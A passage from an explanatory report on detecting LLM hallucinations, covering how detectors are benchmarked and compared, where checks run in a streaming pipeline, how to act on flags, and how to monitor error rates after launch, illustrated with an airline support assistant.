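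*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six popular datasets supply ready-made answers instead of using a model's own, and that the right answers often differ in style from the wrong ones. On HaluEval, a score based only on word similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98. One of the paper's probes scored 0.96 on the ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

The paper treats HaluBench as free of this problem, and two probes scored 0.91 on it. But HaluBench's wrong answers are altered versions of correct ones, and the paper's own word-similarity score reached 0.77, so part of the 0.91 may also come from style.

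### Comparisons on the same data

Since 2025, several studies have run many detectors on the same answers. The broadest is by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, who tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four models, with labels from GPT-4o mini. The table gives part of their results as AUROC, with Llama 3.1 8B before the slash and Qwen3 14B after it:

| Detector | Questions | RAG | Summaries |
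|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.74 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.54 |
| SAPLMA (probe trained on labeled answers) | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
| MIND (probe trained without human labels) | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.66 |

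The most consistent result is that probes trained on similar data do best on average. *FLaG* (2026) also found this, with methods without training leading only on particular datasets. Access to activations isn't enough by itself to make a detector more accurate. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that use activations, those that use probabilities and those that use only text each had an average AUROC of about 0.66. Individual detectors that use activations averaged from 0.57 to 0.75.

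Trained probes may lose their lead when the task changes. *FLaG* reports that its detector worked nearly as well on new question sets as on the one it was trained on. But when Hussain and Kantarcioglu moved a probe from HaluBench to RAGTruth, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.52. *FLaG*'s examples are all sets of factual questions, which may explain the difference.

The studies also report different scores on RAGTruth. *PARALLAX* reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although its table includes one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. It puts SAPLMA at 0.46, while Li and colleagues measured 0.70 to 0.78 on prompts from the same dataset, and Singh and colleagues reached more than 0.81 with their own classifier. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes may have had too few examples, because they used only 500 RAGTruth answers, while Singh and colleagues trained on more than 10,000.

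Rankings of methods that need no training are much less stable. Semantic entropy was the best of four methods on TriviaQA in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, but one of the weakest in *OpenHalDet*, which drew only five answers per question. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compared 17 methods in 80 experiments. The best method had an average rank of 6.2, where 1 would mean ranking first in every experiment, and many of the top methods did not differ significantly from one another.

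Mittal and Mittal report that the ranking of their four detectors reversed between the two models, with a correlation of −0.80. With only four detectors, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance a third of the time. Their results therefore don't prove a reversal, but they give no reason to trust a ranking of detectors from another model.

Newer models may be harder to check by comparing sampled answers. Pawar and colleagues tested 13 methods on seven datasets with models up to GPT-5.4. On that model, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, and the best method on each dataset reached 0.67 to 0.81. Depending on the dataset, the sampled answers all fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, which makes semantic entropy zero. GPT-5.4 also returned only one candidate token at each position, which limited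 the methods based on probabilities.

Combining signals helped in Pawar and colleagues' 26 comparisons. A classifier that used both token probabilities and disagreement had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 11 comparisons and was within 0.05 of the best in 20. Training it requires labeled answers from the same kind of task. Simpler combinations that need no training labels were competitive, but a company still needs some labeled answers to set their thresholds.

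These studies mostly leave out the small classifiers that compare an answer with its source, which are the natural choice for an assistant like the airline's. But Yi Chen and colleagues tested several of them for choosing which claims to delete. The small entailment models matched or beat language models prompted to rate each claim, and used less than a hundredth of the computation.

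## Where the check runs and what happens after a flag

An application can run a detector before the user sees an answer, as the answer appears, or after the conversation ends. Earlier checks prevent more harm but make the user wait. The application also needs a response to each flag, and some common responses create new errors.

### Before, during or after the answer

| Placement | Added delay | Detectors that fit | Harm it can still prevent |
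|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user sees anything | The time to write the whole answer, plus the check | Entailment classifiers, token-level detectors, a fast judge model | All harm from flagged answers |
| While the answer appears | The time to write the first part, plus one check | Probes, token probabilities, token-level detectors | Harm from the parts not yet shown |
| Afterwards | None | Web searches, repeated answers, several judge models, people | Harm that a correction can prevent in time |

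Most chat applications stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. Holding back the whole answer to check it can add more delay than the detector itself. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that in 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first text appeared after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. But the faster setting shows text before checking it, so it offers less protection.

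Checking one sentence at a time is a compromise. Suppose the airline's assistant writes five sentences at one per second, and each check takes 0.1 seconds:

- **One check at the end:** the passenger sees the whole answer after 5.1 seconds.
- **A pause for a check after each sentence:** the first sentence appears after 1.1 seconds and the last after 5.5.
- **Each check runs while the model writes the next sentence:** the first appears after 1.1 seconds and the last after 5.1.

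*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the third method to block harmful content. This method works only if the detector can check text as fast as the model generates it. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Llama 3 8B took 9.8 milliseconds per token and the 70B version took 99.2. A detector that needs 45 milliseconds per check could check every token from the larger model but would slow down the smaller one. It could keep up with both if it ran once per 20-token sentence.

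A hallucination check may also need more than one sentence of context, since the next sentence may add a condition, such as the deadline for the bereavement fare. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends checking for hallucinations in pieces of 200 to 256 tokens and warns that smaller pieces can miss errors that span two of them. A 150-token airline answer would fit in one piece, so streaming it this way would save no time.

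AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes both options for streamed answers. The synchronous mode holds each piece of text until the check ends. The asynchronous mode shows text immediately and blocks only what follows a flag, so the passenger may read the 90-day promise before the check flags it. The application then has to remove or correct the text on the screen.

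A check that runs after the conversation can use slower, more expensive methods. Datadog estimates that detectors which regenerate the answer often raise costs five- to tenfold, so a company may want to run them only on a sample. If a passenger buys a ticket minutes after reading a false promise, a correction the next morning comes too late for that purchase, but it may prevent other losses. An agent that issues refunds needs a check before the payment, regardless of when its written report is checked.

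### HaluGate

In December 2025 the vLLM project published HaluGate, a pipeline that checks answers against the results of a model's tool calls, such as database lookups. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes how it works:

1. A small classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer will need a factual check. It is meant to skip requests for poems, code or opinions.
2. The software collects the tool results and treats them as the source.
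3. After the model answers, a token-level detector marks the unsupported spans.
4. An entailment model labels each span as contradicted by the source, unverifiable or supported. The software drops the supported ones as false alarms.
5. The application receives the flagged words and a severity score in headers, which are data fields sent ahead of the text. It can also insert a warning, block the answer or just log the result.

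In vLLM's example, the tool returns 1887–1889 as the Eiffel Tower's date and 330 meters as its height, but the model answers 1950 and 500 meters. HaluGate flags both figures as contradictions.

The published delays are:

| Component | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Collecting tool results | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Token-level detector | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Entailment model | 18 ms | 42 ms |
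| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

These totals apply to short sources. By vLLM's own figures, detection takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 milliseconds with 16,000. The application also has to hold the whole answer, because the headers are sent first, and generation typically takes 5 to 30 seconds, also by vLLM's figures. The detector's delay is small by comparison, but a passenger used to streaming would notice the wait for the full answer.

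vLLM also reports that skipping the 35% of prompts that aren't factual makes the system 72.2% more efficient. Skipping 35% of the checks can save only about 35% of the work, unless those prompts have unusually long sources.

Accuracy is a bigger weakness. The token-level detector alone has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model can remove false flags but can't recover hallucinations the detector missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the two together.

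When the model answers from memory, HaluGate has nothing to check the answer against. It marks factual answers as unverified, so the application can show a warning. The prompt classifier was 96.4% accurate on its validation data, but every factual question it skips goes unchecked. It could skip a passenger's fare question that comes in the last line of a long message about a funeral, if the message doesn't resemble the questions it was trained on. An airline's support assistant answers mostly factual questions, so it could drop the classifier and check every answer.

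### Acting on a flag

After a flag, the application can search again. The new search may find a page that the first one missed, but it may also return the same page or an outdated one that supports the false claim.

**Remove or rewrite the claim.** Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three kinds of edit on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. Llama 3.1 70B then judged whether each answer still contained unsupported content:

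| Edit | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text, or delete it | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it, or fall back on the other two | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Two other judge models ranked the edits in the same order but disagreed widely about the size of the improvement. The claims the software kept weren't always useful. In one case, it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming".

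The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. The annotators missed many errors, so some of these edits may have been justified. But the model that chose which claims to edit had a precision of only 40% against the annotators' labels.

Rewriting a correct claim that was flagged by mistake can make it wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected ones up to three times. Human reviewers found that only 284 of the 606 claims rejected in the first pass were real errors. Of 75 distinct correct claims that the checker had rejected, 15 became wrong after rewriting.

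At the end, 1.7% of the answers contained a real error that the checker was still flagging, not counting the errors it had accepted. From a blind review of 100 accepted claims, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. With about seven accepted claims per answer, that is roughly one wrong claim in every four answers, with a margin of error from one in 20 to one in two.

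More rounds of rewriting may not help much. In *VERITYGATE* (2026), a second round raised the share of claims that passed by 0.77 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The paper also recommends counting the verified claims that reach the user, because a system can improve its pass rate by saying less.

**Showing a warning** keeps a correct answer available, but the passenger still doesn't know which rule applies. If only 20% of flags are right, as in the earlier example, passengers will see four needless warnings for every useful one and may start to ignore them. Showing the relevant sentence from the policy page next to the answer would let them check it.

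The application can **abstain** by replacing a flagged answer with an apology, but it may then withhold a good answer. In NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model*, a shop's assistant told a customer it couldn't provide a phone number. The answer was harmless but scored 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the software blocked it.

*PageRecall* (2026) gives a more serious example, from questions about research papers. The check flagged 16 of 41 multiple-choice answers as unsupported, but 15 of those 16 were correct. Withholding all 16 would have cut accuracy from 90% to 54%, so the researchers only recorded the flags. As in the earlier trial of commercial RAG products, these 15 answers may have come from pre-training.

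**Passing the answer to a person** is the safest response if staff have time and access to the current rules. Reviewing the 1,210 flags from 10,000 answers in the earlier example would take about 100 hours at five minutes each, and a storm could produce that many flags in a day. Disagreement between checkers can help staff decide which answers to review first. In the cardiology study, 3 of the 11 accepted claims that a second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 others.

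### Regenerating until an answer passes

An application can also discard a flagged answer and ask the model for another. This recovers from occasional mistakes, but repeated retries favor errors that the detector misses.

Suppose the airline's free cancellation period is now 24 hours, but an old page still says 48. For every 100 drafts the model writes in reply to a question about it:

- 10 give the correct rule, and the detector passes 9 of them.
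- 72 invent some other rule, and the detector flags them all.
- 18 repeat the 48-hour rule, and the detector passes them all because the old page supports them.

The 48-hour rule appears in a fifth of the wrong drafts before the check and in all the wrong answers that reach passengers after it. With one attempt, the passenger gets a right answer 9% of the time, a wrong answer 18% of the time and no answer 73% of the time.

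Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for what happens with up to N attempts:

probability of delivering a right answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that a draft is right and passes (0.09), and s is the probability that it passes, right or wrong (0.27). One third of the answers that pass (a / s) are right, however many attempts the application allows. With ten attempts, the passenger gets a right answer 32% of the time, a wrong answer 64% of the time and no answer 4% of the time.

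The next table covers 1,000 questions. The model always answers 970 of them correctly, and the other 30 are like the cancellation question. The detector flags 10% of correct drafts, independently each time. Staff handle any question without a passing answer, and the costs are the earlier $5 per staff check and $650 per wrong answer:

| Attempts allowed | Wrong answers delivered | Questions for staff | Total cost |
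|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 119 | $4,100 |
| 2 | 9 | 26 | $6,200 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | $8,000 |
| 10 | 19 | 1 | $12,400 |

Without a detector, 27 wrong answers would reach passengers. A single check stops about 22 of them, but allowing ten attempts lets 14 of those through. Regenerating would make more sense if errors did little harm or staff time were expensive.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that imperfect tests accepted some faulty code in programming tasks. When they penalized wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the compute each attempt used.

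Adding more judge models doesn't necessarily solve it. In data Iyengar analyzed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts made almost no difference on those problems but helped on a set of science questions. The check against the airline's refund system, described earlier, would catch the 48-hour rule.

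### Monitoring after launch

Teams rely heavily on drift alarms and scores from judge models to monitor live applications, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review. As noted earlier, neither reliably measures how many answers are wrong.

People therefore need to keep labeling a sample of answers, including some that the detector passed. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a live system that does this with about 300 items a week. The sample includes text that the judge model approved, sent for revision or rejected, and at least three people label each item. Labelers should not see the detector's verdict, because it can influence their labels.

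A sample like this needs to be weighted by each group's share of traffic. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 1,210 of 10,000 answers, of which 240 were wrong, and passed 8,790, of which 60 were wrong. If the airline labels 150 answers from each group, it should find about 30 errors among the flagged answers and one among the rest. Pooling the two groups gives an error rate of about 10%, while weighting them gives the true rate of 3%. But the estimate of missed errors is based on only about one error, so the airline should label more of the answers that passed.

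The company can also estimate the error rate from the flags alone if it knows the detector's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR). Flags come from both wrong and correct answers, so

flag rate = TPR × error rate + FPR × (1 − error rate)

error rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models. With a flag rate of 12.1%, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, the estimated hallucination rate is (12.1 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 3%.

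When errors are rare, a small mistake in the false positive rate (FPR) has a large effect on the estimated error rate. With an FPR of 9%, the estimate is 4.4%. With 11%, it is 1.6%, and with 13%, it falls below zero, which is impossible. A negative estimate occurred in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one dataset had only three labeled examples for estimating the relevant rate. Measuring an FPR of 10% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 correct answers.

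A low TPR makes it hard to estimate the true error rate from the judge's flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge model monitoring agents that handle transactions for a live service caught only about 20% of the known kinds of fault. At that rate, if the judge flags 10% of the agents' turns, the true share of faulty turns could be 29 to 56%. The paper presents this as a rough illustration, because it measured kinds of fault rather than individual turns. If such a judge flags nothing, the company has learned almost nothing about the error rate.

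A rise in flags may also come from a change in the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly running the judge on a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Because the examples stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge.

A test by Iyengar shows why a detector needs a new threshold when the assistant's model changes. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare the wrong answers of two Llama models. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19 scoring models. The difference disappeared once Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

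A new prompt can have a similar effect by making answers longer or changing their format. New documents can also make old labels wrong. When the airline cuts its cancellation period from 48 hours to 24, every stored answer that says 48 becomes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the threshold and the judge's version with each labeled sample, so a team can trace why a rate has changed.

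### Evidence from live applications

No published report from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how many errors reached users before and after a company added a detector. The closest is a 2024 claim from the delivery company DoorDash, which described a support chatbot with a live check, a judge model for monitoring and a process for fixing recurring problems. According to ZenML's *Building a High-Quality RAG-based Support System with LLM Guardrails and Quality Monitoring*, the system reduced hallucinations by 90%, but this is DoorDash's own figure and doesn't separate the effect of the live check from that of the other improvements.

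More recent field studies measure only part of the problem. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a test of a deployed Korean financial assistant. Assessors found faults in 960 of 2,265 answers. Experts examined 434 of the faulty answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which suggests that about 22% of all answers were hallucinations if those 434 were typical of the 960. The study gives no comparable rate with a detector in place.

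*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compares two versions of a live customer support agent. Reviewers found unsupported claims in 5.0% of answers from a fine-tuned version and 0.6% of answers from one also trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for such claims. The improvement came from training, not a runtime check, which suggests that a company should compare adding a detector with improving the training, as well as with doing nothing.

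An airline could run the missing experiment by sending a random half of its conversations through the detector and having people label the answers that passengers receive. If the detector cuts the error rate from 3% to 0.7%, about 530 labeled answers from each half would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At two minutes per answer, labeling all of them would take about 35 hours.
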